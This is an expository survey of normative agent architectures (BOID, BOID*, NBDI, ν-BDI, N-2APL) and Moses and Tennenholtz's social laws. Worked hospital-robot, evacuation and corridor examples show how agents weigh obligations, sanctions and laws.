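For social intentions, an obligation can also block an outcome or justify moving on to the next outcome. Desires need less support, since the agent desires q if a rule that applies lists q and no stronger rule that applies supports the opposite. Two equally strong rules can therefore give the agent contradictory desires but not contradictory goals, because neither rule gives it a goal unless it prefers one of them.

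### A derivation

Suppose a hospital robot has a parcel to deliver. In order of preference, it can take the lift (b₁), cross a closed ward (b₂), use a ramp (b₃) or phone a nurse to collect the parcel (b₄). The lift is broken and the hospital forbids crossing the ward. A second rule tells the robot to phone the nurse whenever a delivery is late, which this one is. With a₁ for "there is a parcel to deliver" and a₂ for "the delivery is late", this has the same structure as an example from Governatori and colleagues:

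- facts: a₁, a₂, not-b₁, and an obligation to bring about not-b₂
- rule r: a₁ ⇒ b₁ ⊙ b₂ ⊙ b₃ ⊙ b₄
- rule s: a₂ ⇒ b₄.

The robot's attitudes follow in these steps:

1. No rule supports the opposite of any outcome, so all four are desires.
2. The first outcome in r is b₁, so taking the lift is a goal.
3. The robot knows that b₁ is false, so it cannot intend to take the lift. It moves on to b₂ and intends to cross the ward.
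4. The obligation prevents b₂ from being a social intention. The robot moves on to b₃, so its social intention is to use the ramp.
5. Rule r does not get as far as b₄ for goals, intentions or social intentions. But b₄ comes first in s, so phoning the nurse is also a goal, an intention and a social intention.

The robot intends to cross the ward without having that as a goal, so this logic does not satisfy Rao and Georgeff's axiom that whatever an agent intends is also one of its goals. The robot also has a forbidden intention and a permitted alternative. Governatori and colleagues let the agent or its designer decide which to act on. To keep the robot out of the ward, the designer has to make it act only on its social intentions.

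This separation can help check a plan. Governatori and colleagues describe a glasses manufacturer that uses a laser to shape its lenses. A new regulation forbids using the laser unless the staff wear protective goggles, and the company has not bought any. The logic shows that the production process achieves its objective but breaks the regulation. Once the company gets the goggles, the process also complies.

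### What fast computation leaves out

An algorithm can work out all of an agent's attitudes in time at most proportional to the size of the theory, or O(S), where S is the number of rules plus the number of occurrences of basic statements or their negations. Each time the algorithm proves a statement, it shrinks the theory by deleting that statement from the conditions of other rules, discarding rules that can no longer apply, and shortening the lists of outcomes.

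The algorithm is fast partly because it does not search through alternative goal sets. When two rules of equal strength conflict, it adopts neither conclusion, whereas BOID would build a separate goal set for each.

The logic guarantees that an agent never intends both an outcome and its negation, if the given facts are consistent and the ranking of the rules contains no cycles. It does not account for the fact that three deliveries together would drain the robot's battery unless the designer adds rules for this. Rules about people or rooms also have to be written out separately for each one, which can make S very large.

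Belief rules can extend an agent's goals. If Alice usually brings John chocolates when she visits him, her desire to visit can give her a desire to bring chocolates. Governatori and colleagues let the designer choose which attitudes can spread in this way, but they do not try to exclude every side effect. In their view, a patient who goes to the dentist knowing the treatment will hurt intends to suffer some of the pain.

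### Reasoning backwards from a purpose

Putting beliefs first does not prevent all wishful thinking in BOID. Suppose an agent wants decaf coffee and believes that it can have decaf only if decaf is available. If the designer writes this belief as "have decaf → decaf is available", the belief rule does not apply until the desire rule adds "have decaf". The belief rule then adds "decaf is available", so the agent concludes that there is decaf because it wants some.

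In *BOID\**, Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts (2022) attribute the problem to using the same kind of rule for beliefs and desires. Beliefs should fit the world, but an agent acts to make the world fit its desires. In their revised architecture, BOID\*, rules for obligations and desires run from a purpose to what it requires, as in "to have dinner, buy pasta". The agent starts with an outcome it wants or ought to bring about for its own sake and works backwards until it reaches an action or a condition that it cannot trace back further.

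In one example, the agent reasons backwards from having dinner to buying pasta, and from buying pasta to going to the supermarket. It then forms intentions in the opposite order: to go to the supermarket, to buy pasta if it goes there, and to have dinner if it buys the pasta. In the coffee example, the chain ends in a condition rather than an action, so the agent intends to have decaf if it is available. This intention becomes an active goal only when the agent has separate grounds for believing that decaf is available. If the agent is certain that there is no decaf, it intends not to have any.

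Pandžić and colleagues argue that the direction of the rules also separates means from side effects, which Rao and Georgeff's axioms could not do. For example, reasoning backwards from the goal of a tooth filling leads to sitting in the dentist's chair but not to the pain.

In their main example, an agent on its way to lunch with a friend sees a drowning child. It has promised to meet the friend, but it ought to help the child and cannot do both. In the original BOID, a designer could get the right result by ranking the rule "if a child is drowning, help" above the rule "if you have promised, meet your friend". Pandžić and colleagues object that this ranking does not show why helping is more important. In BOID\*, the agent's reason for helping is to save a life, and its reason for meeting its friend is to keep a promise. The designer ranks saving a life above keeping promises, so the agent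 adopts the intention to help and gives the earlier intention the lowest priority.

### Is a fixed order too coarse?

An agent type settles every conflict between the same two components the same way. A social agent takes the cheap room whether this saves its employer $5 or $500, and whether the walk to the venue takes ten minutes or an hour. Dignum and colleagues object that an agent with a fixed order does not distinguish between the consequences of different situations.

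Dastani and van der Torre accept that an agent may rank some obligations above some desires and other desires above other obligations. They suggest splitting the components into smaller ones and ranking those. For example, the designer could rank serious obligations above desires and minor obligations below them. The original calculation still works because ρ assigns a number to each rule, not just to each component.

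This handles any conflict the designer foresees, but eight components can be ranked in 40,320 ways, so an observer who knows an agent's type, such as "social", can no longer tell which obligations it will fulfil. The ranking still compares rules one at a time, so a single serious obligation can defeat any number of strong desires, as in Doyle's example of the 1,001 propositions.

Governatori and colleagues also let a designer rank individual rules. In their example, a person does not want to go to Italy in August but has the goal of going to Rome for their parents' wedding anniversary. The designer can rank the rule that going to Rome means going to Italy above the rule against going to Italy in August, without changing how the agent resolves other conflicts. For social intentions, however, an obligation always overrides a competing desire, and only a rule that yields an obligation can defeat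 it. An agent with a good reason to break a minor rule can form an ordinary intention to do so, but not a social one.

BOID\* makes the reasons for a ranking easier to see but does not make the ranking more flexible. If the ranking always puts saving a life before keeping a promise, the agent follows that order even when the risk to life is tiny and the promise is important. Pandžić and colleagues plan to replace priorities with further rules that put obligations above desires in some situations. A designer would then have to decide what happens when those rules conflict.

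The best argument for fixed orders is that designers cannot foresee every conflict. Dastani and van der Torre point out that in many applications designers cannot specify what an agent should do in each situation, so they have to describe its behaviour in more general terms. A broad order covers cases nobody planned for, and designers can add exceptions for the cases they do foresee. The hotel agent could follow the social order by default, but rank its desire for a close room above its duty to take a cheap one when the saving is less than $20.

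## How an agent decides whether to adopt or break a norm

A BOID agent can turn an obligation into a goal without checking who issued the obligation or whether the agent has any reason to comply. By contrast, in the 1990s the cognitive scientists Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rosaria Conte and their colleagues argued that a norm changes an autonomous agent's goals only if the agent recognises the norm and has its own reason to adopt it. The reason may be that the agent agrees with the norm or that it fears a fine.

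A norm can therefore fail to affect behaviour at several points. A hospital robot may not be told that a ward has closed, or may think the closure applies only to cleaning robots. It may accept that the closure applies to it and still cross the ward because the delivery matters more than the penalty. If it decides to comply, it still needs a plan that avoids the ward.

### Recognising and adopting a norm

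To decide about a norm, an agent needs to know more than what the norm requires. López y López, Luck and d'Inverno, in *A Normative Framework for Agent-Based Systems*, describe a norm by seven components:

- the goals it sets (for a prohibition, a state to avoid)
- the agents it addresses
- the agents that benefit from it
- the context in which it applies
- exceptions, in which nobody may punish an agent for not complying
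- rewards for compliance
- punishments for violation.

Expressing norms as goals lets agents choose how to comply, but some norms are about the means. Meneguzzi, Rodrigues and colleagues give an example in *BDI Reasoning with Normative Considerations*: a person under the influence of opiates has broken the law if they took heroin, but not if a doctor prescribed them morphine. Norms in their model can therefore concern actions as well as outcomes.

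In the framework of López y López and colleagues, an agent adopts a norm if it has not already done so, the norm is addressed to it, a recognised authority issued the norm, and the agent has reasons to stay in the society. It has such reasons if it can still achieve its important goals, even though its duties hinder other goals. The agent then makes its own copy of the norm, from which it can derive new goals. Making this copy corresponds to what Conte and Castelfranchi called internalising a norm.

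The condition about staying applies to the society as a whole, not to each norm. A robot that depends on the hospital's network may adopt every norm the managers issue, including some it will later break. Adopting a norm commits the agent only to taking it into account.

The authority check protects the agent from impostors. Neto, da Silva and de Lucena omit it from the norm-belief-desire-intention architecture they present in *NBDI*. An NBDI agent adopts any new norm addressed to it by name or role. A visitor could therefore add to the hospital robot's duties by sending it a well-formed norm, although the robot would still weigh whether to comply.

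An adopted norm has no effect until it becomes active. In both models, a norm becomes active when the agent's beliefs match the situation it describes. For example, a ban on flying in bad weather is inactive while the agent believes the weather is good.

### Goals lost by complying and goals lost to punishment

López y López and colleagues next have the agent work out which of its current goals each active norm would hinder. They describe in detail a "pressured" strategy, under which the agent complies only if punishment threatens one of its goals.

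| | Punishment hinders some goals | Punishment hinders no goals |
|---|---|---|
| Complying hinders no goals | Comply | Violate |
| Complying hinders some goals | Comply if the goals lost to punishment are more important | Violate |

The right-hand column shows how much this strategy relies on enforcement. A pressured agent ignores any norm that lacks an effective punishment, even if complying would have no downside for it. Lopez y Lopez's thesis, *Social Power and Norms* (2003), also models other kinds of agent, including greedy and rebellious ones and agents that imitate or reciprocate what others do. She ran experiments on societies of similar agents and on mixed societies, such as social agents living alongside rebellious ones, and compared them using t-tests.

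Once the agent has decided, it updates its goals. Let G be its current goals and N the goals set by the norms it has accepted. Its new goals are

G′ = (G ∪ N) \ (H ∪ R ∪ P),

where H contains the goals that the accepted norms hinder, R those that rewards will achieve for the agent, and P those that it will lose to punishment for the norms it has rejected.

Suppose the robot wants to cross the ward, use the fast charger this evening and restock a cupboard. The hospital bans robots from the ward. It rewards compliance by having a porter restock the cupboard and punishes violations by withdrawing access to the fast charger. If the robot complies, it adopts the goal of staying out of the ward, keeps the goal of using the charger, and drops the goals of crossing the ward and restocking the cupboard. If it violates the ban, it keeps those two goals but drops the goal of using the charger.

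The robot gives up the charger as soon as it decides to violate the ban, because López y López and colleagues assume for simplicity that punishment always follows. If nobody noticed the violation, the robot would have needlessly abandoned a goal it could have achieved.

### Scoring norms before forming intentions

Neto and colleagues want an agent to be able to form desires without any influence from norms, so in NBDI, norms affect only which desires the agent turns into intentions and which plans it uses.

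The agent gives each active norm two scores, one for complying and one for violating. The score for complying rises if the norm requires something the agent already wants and falls if the norm prohibits it. Rewards can only raise this score. The agent intends to comply if complying scores at least as high as violating.

In the paper's example, a rescue agent wants to evacuate aid workers from a dangerous area in bad weather. Its commander has issued three norms, and each relevant component counts for one point.

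| Norm | Score for complying | Score for violating |
|---|---|---|
| Evacuate the stranded workers | +3 | −1 |
| Do not evacuate workers in bad weather | −1 | −2 |
| Do not use helicopters in bad weather | +1 | −1 |

Each of the three norms is worth following on its own. But the agent cannot both evacuate the workers and refrain from evacuating them, so it compares two combinations. Obeying the order to evacuate and breaking the weather ban scores 3 − 2 = 1, while breaking the order and obeying the ban scores −1 − 1 = −2, so the agent decides to evacuate. It then lowers the priority of plans that use helicopters and chooses another way to reach the workers.

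The scores in the table do not quite follow from the rules in the paper. The punishments in this example are obligations to hand back troops or helicopters. Under the rules, such an obligation can raise the score for violating a norm, if it requires something the agent wants anyway, but it cannot lower that score. The scores for violating should therefore be 0. The agent would then reject the weather ban immediately, because complying with it scores −1. It would still evacuate the workers.

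A more serious gap is that the agent misses conflicts over means, because it compares only obligations and prohibitions that mention the same state. If helicopters were the only way to reach the workers, it would not detect that the order to evacuate conflicts with the helicopter ban. It would intend to obey both norms and would lower the priority of the helicopter plan, but it would still choose that plan because it had no other.

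Neto and colleagues implemented the example on the Normative Jason agent platform. They did not measure how well the agents decide, and were still designing an experiment to compare NBDI with other approaches.

Giving every component one point is crude, because some norms matter more than others and an agent may be unsure whether a norm applies. Natalia Criado and colleagues addressed this with n-BDI, in which attitudes have degrees and the agent looks for a coherent set of them. In MaNEA, an architecture from the same group, agents consider how certain the facts are, how important a norm is in its context and whether it is relevant. Meneguzzi and colleagues find this approach very expressive but think designers would struggle to set all the numbers, because their combined effect may be hard to predict.

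### Checking plans against norms

A norm may forbid only some ways of carrying out a plan. If one area is unsafe, a rescue agent can still use its evacuation plan to take people elsewhere. *Nu-BDI*, by Meneguzzi, Vasconcelos and colleagues, therefore attaches norms to the individual steps of a plan. For example, a ban on evacuating people to area 3 adds the condition "destination ≠ 3" to the evacuation step. The agent can check these conditions when it fills in the details of a plan, before it starts to act. The computation needed to attach them grows with the product of the numbers of plans, steps and norms.

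The method mishandles bans that cover a range. To turn a prohibition into a condition on a step, the procedure negates each part of the prohibition separately. A ban on areas 3 to 6 applies to areas that are "at least 3 and at most 6". Negating both parts gives "less than 3 and greater than 6", which no area satisfies, so the agent would reject every evacuation. The correct condition is "less than 3 or greater than 6".

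In the basic version, the agent takes the first plan that meets all the conditions. Meneguzzi and colleagues considered this inadequate because some tasks are impossible without breaking a norm, so they also let the agent rank plans by utility, with a penalty for violations. They illustrated the design with an evacuation scenario but did not report an experiment.

The later and more detailed version, ν-BDI, simulates each plan before choosing one. Meneguzzi and colleagues calculate a plan's utility as

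utility = base value + f × w_f − v × w_v,

where f is the number of norms the plan fulfils, v the number it violates, and w_f and w_v are the weights for each fulfilment and violation. A designer can make the agent strict by setting the base values and w_f to 0 and discarding every plan with a negative score. Another option is to limit how many violations a plan may contain.

In the example, area 1 floods. The agent plans to isolate the area, evacuate its residents to another area and send in emergency services from a third. One norm forbids evacuating people to an unsafe area, and another requires the emergency services to come from areas 2 to 4. The table shows the six ways to fill in the plan, with base values left out and both weights set to 1.

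| Evacuate to | Send services from | Ban on unsafe areas | Duty to send nearby services | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | Violated | Fulfilled | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | Violated | Fulfilled | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | Violated | Violated | −2 |
| 3 | 4 | Fulfilled | Fulfilled | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | Fulfilled | Violated | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | Fulfilled | Violated | 0 |

The simulation matters because area 2 becomes unsafe only when the agent isolates area 1. An agent that checked only the norms in force at the start would miss this ban.

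With equal weights, however, evacuating people to an unsafe area while sending help from nearby scores the same as evacuating them to a safe area while sending help from too far away. A designer who thinks the first mistake is worse has to give each norm its own weight.

The winning plan also fulfils the duty without helping anyone in area 1 after the evacuation. It sends emergency services from area 4, where there are none, but the duty requires only the action of sending them, not their arrival. The only emergency worker the agent knows of, Lee, is in area 3. The only plan that brings Lee to the flood evacuates people to area 2, which is unsafe at that moment but becomes safe again once Lee has been sent in. An agent would choose this plan only if its base value exceeded that of the winning plan by more than 2.

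Meneguzzi and colleagues tested ν-BDI on a hypothetical evacuation and concluded that the computing time needed to reason about norms stays within reasonable bounds. This does not show that the agents break norms at the right moments. The researchers also assume that actions always succeed, so an agent cannot allow for the chance of violating a norm by accident.

### Sanctions and deadlines

*Programming Norm-Aware Agents* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2012) presents N-2APL, a programming language in which each obligation has a deadline and a sanction. In the paper's example, a researcher who has agreed to review conference papers will be blacklisted if the reviews are late.

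The agent adopts each obligation as a goal, with a priority that depends on how much it wants to avoid the sanction. It checks whether a plan's effects include anything forbidden, but does not turn prohibitions into goals. It faces one sanction for failing to meet an obligation, but a sanction every time it violates a prohibition. For example, a conference that limits papers to eight pages rejects every longer paper the agent submits.

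The agent then looks for a schedule. It can include a plan only if

start time + time still needed ≤ deadline,

and it can carry out only one plan at a time if the plans need its full attention. Suppose the researcher has a family emergency that will take four hours and cannot wait. Two reviews take three hours each and are due in eight and nine hours. After the emergency, the researcher can finish either review by the seventh hour, but would finish the other in the tenth, which is too late for both deadlines. The agent therefore writes the review with the worse sanction and accepts the sanction for the other. If the later deadline were in ten hours, it could write both by starting with the more urgent one.

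Alechina and colleagues use rankings because an agent may know that one sanction is worse than another without knowing how much worse. For example, missing a review for a major conference may be worse than missing one for a workshop, but it is unclear whether it is as bad as missing two workshop reviews. Their agent always avoids a higher-ranked sanction, however many lower-ranked ones it incurs. They accept this familiar drawback of strict rankings because the agent's deliberation would otherwise be intractable.

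An N-2APL agent has been shown to commit to plans that achieve its most important goals and obligations on time while respecting its most important prohibitions. This result depends on the agent knowing in advance how long each plan will take. For example, a researcher who underestimates how long a review will take can follow the method correctly and still miss deadlines.

### How large a sanction has to be

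Suppose a nurse asks the hospital robot for medicine. Taking it through the closed ward is worth 60 points. Taking the long way round is worth 30, because the medicine arrives late. The hospital detects half of all violations and fines the robot S points for each one it detects. The robot's expected scores are

- crossing the ward: 60 − 0.5 × S
- going round: 30.

A robot that maximises its expected score complies only if S is greater than 60. In general, if the forbidden plan is worth F, the lawful plan L, and the chance of detection is p, the robot complies only if

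S > (F − L) / p.

| Chance of detection | The fine must exceed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 30 |
| 50% | 60 |
| 25% | 120 |
| 10% | 300 |

These figures assume that a caught robot still delivers the medicine and keeps its 60 points. If the hospital instead stops the robot and gives it no points, crossing is worth 0.5 × 60 − 0.5 × S, or 30 − 0.5 × S. Any fine is then enough to make the robot go round.

The pressured agent, NBDI, ν-BDI and N-2APL all leave the chance of detection out of their calculations. With a fine of 40, the expected value of crossing is 60 − 20 = 40, so a robot that considers the odds crosses the ward. A ν-BDI agent with a violation weight of 40 and no bonus for compliance scores the crossing at 20 and goes round. The pressured agent also goes round if it treats prompt delivery as a separate goal worth 30, since it expects to lose 40. Agents that treat punishment as certain will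 obey some norms that an agent that considered the odds would break. López y López and colleagues knew of models based on the probability of getting caught, but thought them too specific to cover the different ways agents respond to norms.

Once a violation is detected, someone also has to impose the fine. In the same framework, an enforcement norm assigns this duty to particular agents so that offenders are not punished several times for one violation. But these enforcers may neglect their duty. If they fine the robot in only four out of five detected cases, the chance of a fine falls to 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and the fine must exceed 75. The hospital could add a norm that punishes negligent enforcers, then another for those who fail to punish them, and so on. López y López and colleagues let the designer decide where to stop.

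A hard restriction avoids these calculations. If the robot has no plan that crosses the ward, or the door is locked, it goes round whether crossing is worth 60 points or 500. A fine would have to exceed 940 points to deter the robot from a crossing worth 500 when half of violations go undetected.

### When should an agent be able to break a norm?

The main argument for letting agents break norms is that emergencies may require it. Meneguzzi and colleagues describe autonomous vehicles that evacuate people after a natural disaster. Rules about altitude and right of way keep the vehicles from interfering with each other. But if one of them finds a critically ill survivor, breaking such a rule may be the only way to save the person. An agent can't break the rule if its designer has removed every forbidden plan.

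A designer can sometimes deal with emergencies by writing exceptions. The hospital could close the ward to robots except when a patient inside needs urgent medicine. A robot that enters in that case does not violate the norm, and nobody may punish it. Such an exception can be part of a hard restriction if the designer foresaw the emergency and the robot can recognise it. Deliberate violation is useful mainly for emergencies that the designer did not foresee.

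The drawback of this flexibility is that compliance depends on the agent's own estimates. If the robot wrongly values the crossing at 200 points instead of 60, a fine of 100 no longer deters it, since the fine would have to exceed 340. The robot might also underestimate the chance of detection. A sanction has no effect if it takes away something the agent does not want. A hard restriction does not require the designer to know what the robot values, so it is safer when a single violation could do irreversible harm. It also takes less computation, since a strict ν-BDI agent can reject a plan at its first violation without simulating the rest.

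Contradictory norms are more difficult for strict agents to handle. Suppose the hospital bans robots from the ward but also requires the robot to take a defibrillator to a patient inside. If both norms are hard, the robot has no admissible plan, as with the two conflicting duties in the table of goal sets. Even waiting outside violates the duty to deliver.

If the norms are soft, the robot can still act, but the designs differ in how well they guide it:

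- An N-2APL agent avoids the worse sanction. If the penalty for entering the ward is higher than the penalty for failing to deliver, the patient does not get the defibrillator.
- A ν-BDI agent gives both plans the same score if their base values are equal and every norm has the same weight. Meneguzzi and colleagues provide a way to detect contradictory norms but leave resolving them to other work.
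- An NBDI agent misses the conflict, because one norm mentions the delivery and the other mentions the ward.
- A pressured agent compares each norm with its existing goals, so it may accept both norms and end up with goals that it cannot achieve together.

Sanctions can settle such conflicts sensibly only if they reflect how much each violation matters. An N-2APL agent uses the size of fines to rank norms, so if a hospital set a high fine for entering the ward because violations are hard to detect, the agent would treat staying out as more important than the patient. Improving detection at the door would let the hospital lower the fine without encouraging more violations.

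## Social laws on actions and the goals they leave attainable

Fines and priorities influence how a single agent decides, while a rule on actions that every agent follows also changes what each agent can expect of the others. If all the robots in a hospital keep to the right of the corridors, each of them can plan a delivery without knowing where the others are going.

*Artificial Social Systems*, by Moses and Tennenholtz, made such rules an explicit part of designing multi-agent systems. An artificial social system is a set of restrictions on agents that share an environment and pursue separate goals. It lies between full central control and no restrictions at all. In a warehouse with fifty robots, a central controller could choose every action, but the communication and computation required would grow quickly with the number of robots, and a fault in the controller could stop them all.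 Without any restrictions, the robots would have to resolve each conflict as it arose, which would be too late to prevent a collision.

### States, actions and social laws

In Moses and Tennenholtz's basic model, each agent i is always in one of a finite number of local states, which describe its situation from its own point of view. In state s, it can choose any action from a set Aᵢ(s). All agents act at once, and each agent's next state depends on every agent's current state and action.

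A goal is a state that the agent wants to reach. A plan assigns an action to each of the agent's states. A plan guarantees a goal if the agent reaches the goal by following the plan, wherever the other agents start and whatever they do.

A social law replaces each set Aᵢ(s) with a subset A′ᵢ(s). A plan then has to work only against the actions the law still allows. For example, a driver has no plan that guarantees a safe crossing of a junction if a waiting car may pull out at any moment. A law that makes the waiting car give way makes such a plan possible.

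Moses and Tennenholtz also give a version with possible worlds, in which each agent has a set of physically possible actions and a set of legal ones. Every legal action must be possible, and the agent must always have at least one legal action. If an agent cannot tell two worlds apart, the same actions must be legal in both, so it always knows what it may do. Doing nothing counts as an action, so a law can make inaction illegal and thereby require an agent to put out a fire, for example.

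These models represent little of the agent's mind. In *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) gave their agents only states and actions, so that all the complexity would come from having several agents.

### Socially acceptable goals

A social law takes away some of an agent's actions, which may make certain goals unattainable, but it also restricts all other agents, which may make other goals attainable or easier to achieve. For example, if passengers have to queue for a bus, nobody can board ahead of the queue, but weaker or more polite passengers can count on getting a seat in turn.

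Moses and Tennenholtz call the goals that a law leaves an agent able to attain its socially acceptable goals. When designing a law, they start from the goals and work towards the law. The designer first chooses a set of acceptable goals and a set of acceptable worlds. The law then has to meet two conditions:

- As long as all agents obey, the world never leaves the acceptable set.
- In every world that the agents can reach lawfully, an agent with an acceptable goal has a legal plan that achieves it, provided the others obey.

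For example, a law about a birthday cake might let anyone who wants a piece have one but prevent anyone from eating the whole cake.

### The golden mean problem

A social law must be strict enough to keep agents from constantly interfering with each other, but permissive enough to leave them the actions they need. Moses and Tennenholtz call the search for this compromise the golden mean problem.

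In their simplest version, n agents each choose one strategy from the same set S. For each acceptable goal g, a function u_g gives the value, between 0 and 1, that an agent with that goal gets from its own strategy and those of the others. The designer chooses a required value ε and looks for a set of allowed strategies S′ ⊆ S such that

for every acceptable goal g, there is an s in S′ with u_g(s, σ) ≥ ε for all σ in S′ⁿ⁻¹.

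Here σ stands for the strategies of the other n − 1 agents. For each acceptable goal, an agent must therefore have a lawful strategy that is good enough against every lawful choice by the others.

Suppose two robots meet in a corridor, and each can keep right, keep left or wait. For a robot that wants to cross, crossing is worth 0.9 if both keep to the same side, 0 if they choose opposite sides and 0.5 if the other robot waits, because the crossing robot must then steer around the waiting one. Waiting is worth 0, since the robot does not cross. The required value is 0.8.

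Now suppose a robot might also have the goal of blocking the corridor, which is worth 1 if the robot waits and 0 otherwise. The table shows the highest value a robot can guarantee itself under each possible law.

| Allowed strategies | Crossing | Blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.9 | 0 |
| Left | 0.9 | 0 |
| Wait | 0 | 1 |
| Right, left | 0 | 0 |
| Right, wait | 0.5 | 1 |
| Left, wait | 0.5 | 1 |
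| Right, left, wait | 0 | 1 |

If crossing is the only acceptable goal, either "keep right" or "keep left" works. Allowing both sides does not, because one robot may keep right while the other keeps left. If blocking is acceptable too, no law reaches 0.8 for both goals. A robot can block the corridor only if waiting is legal, but then a robot that wants to cross can count on no more than 0.5.

The designer therefore has to remove blocking from the list of acceptable goals or lower the required value to 0.5, which would make "keep right or wait" sufficient. The formula does not show which is better. A hospital might want to keep blocking as an acceptable goal if, for example, a robot has to hold a corridor clear for an emergency team.

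### Why the designer does the hard work in advance

The number of possible laws that permit the robots at least one strategy grows from seven when there are three strategies to more than a billion when there are thirty. Moses and Tennenholtz proved that deciding whether a suitable law exists is NP-complete, both for the golden mean problem and for their model with states. No known method solves such problems quickly in every case.

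They nevertheless regard the result as fairly good news, because a computer can efficiently check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, so designers can proceed by trial and error. To check a plan in the model with states, a program first marks every configuration in which the agent has reached its goal. It then repeatedly marks the configurations from which the planned action always leads to one already marked. The plan works if this process eventually marks every possible starting configuration.

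Designers also have more time and computing power before the system starts than the agents will have while it runs. If they find no good law, they can change the environment, for example by adding traffic lights. Without such preparation, agents might reach conflicts where a compromise takes far too long to find.

The golden mean problem becomes much easier if there are only a few acceptable goals. Given any law that works, the designer can pick one successful strategy for each goal and ban all the others. The chosen strategies still succeed, because the other agents now have fewer ways to interfere. The designer therefore only needs to try combinations with one strategy per goal. With thirty strategies and two goals, there are at most 30² = 900 combinations.

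Shoham and Tennenholtz worked out traffic laws for robots on an n × n grid, such as the aisles of a warehouse. Their first law requires every robot to keep moving along one winding route through the whole grid. This prevents collisions even if the robots have no sensors, but a robot may have to travel around the entire grid to reach a neighboring point.

The second law assumes that robots can detect others one step away and that the grid has relatively few robots. It lays a coarser grid of one-way streets over the original, gives priority at junctions to the robot that arrives first, and prescribes a route inside each block. A robot that would need t time units on an empty n × n grid can reach its goal in t + 2n, plus an amount that becomes negligible compared with n as the grid grows. On a 1,000 × 1,000 grid, a destination 1,000 steps away takes about 3,000 time units to reach, whereas it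 could take nearly a million under the first law.

Under either law, a robot can always achieve the goal of reaching a given point on the grid, but not always the goal of staying there. Shoham and Tennenholtz noted that a designer would have to provide separate places for idle robots to rest.

In their general model, the designer selects focal states, and a law is useful if an agent can always get from any focal state to any other. Finding a useful law is again NP-complete. It becomes tractable for agents whose states consist of separate components, such as position and arm angle, if only a few laws are relevant to each component.

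### Minimal laws

The shortcut for problems with few goals also shows that a law can satisfy the golden mean formula and still ban strategies unnecessarily. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (2000), in *Choosing social laws for multi-agent systems*, therefore looked for minimal laws. A useful law is minimal if no other useful law imposes only some of its restrictions. "Keep right" is minimal in the corridor, because crossing falls below 0.8 if the designer also allows the robots to keep left, to wait, or both. "Keep left" is minimal too, so this criterion does not always single out one law.

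Their main example is a circular track with several stations. Vehicles can move one station forward, move one back or stay where they are, and two vehicles collide if they are at the same station. A law that makes them all move forward constantly is useful but unnecessarily strict. The minimal law has two rules:

- A vehicle may not stay where it is if the station behind it is occupied.
- It may move back only if both of the two stations behind it are free.

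A vehicle with another right behind it must therefore move forward, which makes room for the one behind. Vehicles can still reach every station because moving forward is always legal, but they can now also pause or reverse when there is space.

This flexibility is valuable if a vehicle's goals change in ways the designer did not foresee. But vehicles can follow the minimal law only if they can detect others two stations away, whereas a vehicle without sensors could follow the stricter law. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz therefore treat simplicity as a separate criterion. They also show that even deciding whether a designer can lift a single ban without making the law useless is NP-hard, or at least as hard as an NP-complete problem.

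Shi and Naumov (2025), in *A Graph-Theoretical Perspective on Law Design for Multiagent Systems*, found that minimising restrictions is NP-hard even when agents act only once. In their example, three factories each have to dump waste into a river once every three days, and the fish die if all three dump on the same day. Giving each factory its own day requires six bans, but three are enough if factory A is banned from dumping on day 1, B on day 2 and C on day 3.

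Each disastrous outcome is a combination of actions, and the law must ban at least one action from each combination. Shi and Naumov show that finding such a law is equivalent to a well-studied problem about covering the edges of a graph, so designers can use existing approximation methods to find laws with few bans.

Their notion of usefulness is weaker than Shoham and Tennenholtz's because it only requires that obedient agents avoid the bad outcomes, so even a law that forbids all actions would count as useful. They expect designers in practice to start from a law that at least permits each agent a safe default action.

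Shi and Naumov also consider laws that always leave someone responsible for the disaster, even if they do not always prevent it. Banning A from dumping on day 1 is enough to achieve this. If all three dump on day 1, A has broken the law. If they all dump on another day, B and C are both responsible, since either could have prevented the disaster by dumping on day 1. This law gives the factories room to negotiate, but the fish may still die if negotiations fail.

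### Laws that agents have no reason to break

Moses and Tennenholtz assume that agents obey every law, and *A Truthful Multiunit Profit-Optimal Mechanism for Synthesizing Social Laws* (2026) describes unconditional obedience as a basic assumption of the field. This assumption is reasonable if one company builds all the robots, but less so if each robot has a different owner, who may program it to break the law when doing so benefits the owner.

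Tennenholtz (1998), in *On stable social laws and qualitative equilibria*, asked which laws agents would follow without enforcement. He considered pairs of cautious agents that judge a strategy by its worst possible result. A law is stable if neither agent can improve its guaranteed result by breaking the law while the other obeys, and if all lawful strategies give an agent the same payoff. "Keep right" is stable in the corridor. If the other robot keeps right, a robot that wants to cross gets a payoff of 0.9 by also keeping right and 0 by keeping left or waiting.

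A law that leaves agents some choice can be more stable than one that requires a specific action. Tennenholtz illustrates this with two investors who can each choose from four options, A to D. If both investors stick to A and B, each earns 1. Option D pays 2 if the other investor has chosen A but 0 if the other has chosen B, and option C does the reverse. If the law requires the first investor to choose A, the second will break the law and choose D. If the law only bans C and D, the second investor does not know whether the first has chosen A or B. Either C or D might then pay 0, so a cautious investor stays with A or B.

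This protection depends on how the agents make decisions. An investor who maximises expected payoff and thinks there is a 60% chance that the other will choose A expects 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 from D, so he or she breaks the law. Tennenholtz extended his analysis to agents that try to minimise their regret, but a designer still has to know which kind of agent the law is for.

Some situations have no stable law. If one agent wants to match the other's choice and the other wants to differ, at least one of them always has a reason to deviate. Deciding whether a stable law exists is NP-complete in general. Where none exists, the designer may have to rely on sanctions.

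A designer may also want to know how many agents can ignore the rules before the system stops working. *Social Laws for Multi-agent Coordination in Stochastic Environments* (Fernandez, Probine and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier measure of this, called k-robustness. In the corridor, "keep right" fails if even one robot disobeys, because a robot on the wrong side reduces the value of the other's crossing to 0.

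### Checking a law by logic and by planning

Moses and Tennenholtz provide a logic for stating what a law is supposed to achieve. One of its formulas means that a group of agents has a lawful plan to bring something about, as long as everyone else obeys the law. A designer can use this formula to specify that every agent with an acceptable goal can achieve it lawfully.

The logic also supports conclusions about what a law must contain. If Alice has an acceptable goal that she can reach only if Bob opens a door, the law must require Bob to open it. Bob can also use the law to rule out goals Alice might have. If he knows that she cannot reach a certain goal unless he opens the door, and the law does not require him to open it, he can infer that this is not her current goal. The inference holds only for acceptable goals, because the law does not guarantee that Alice can reach any others.

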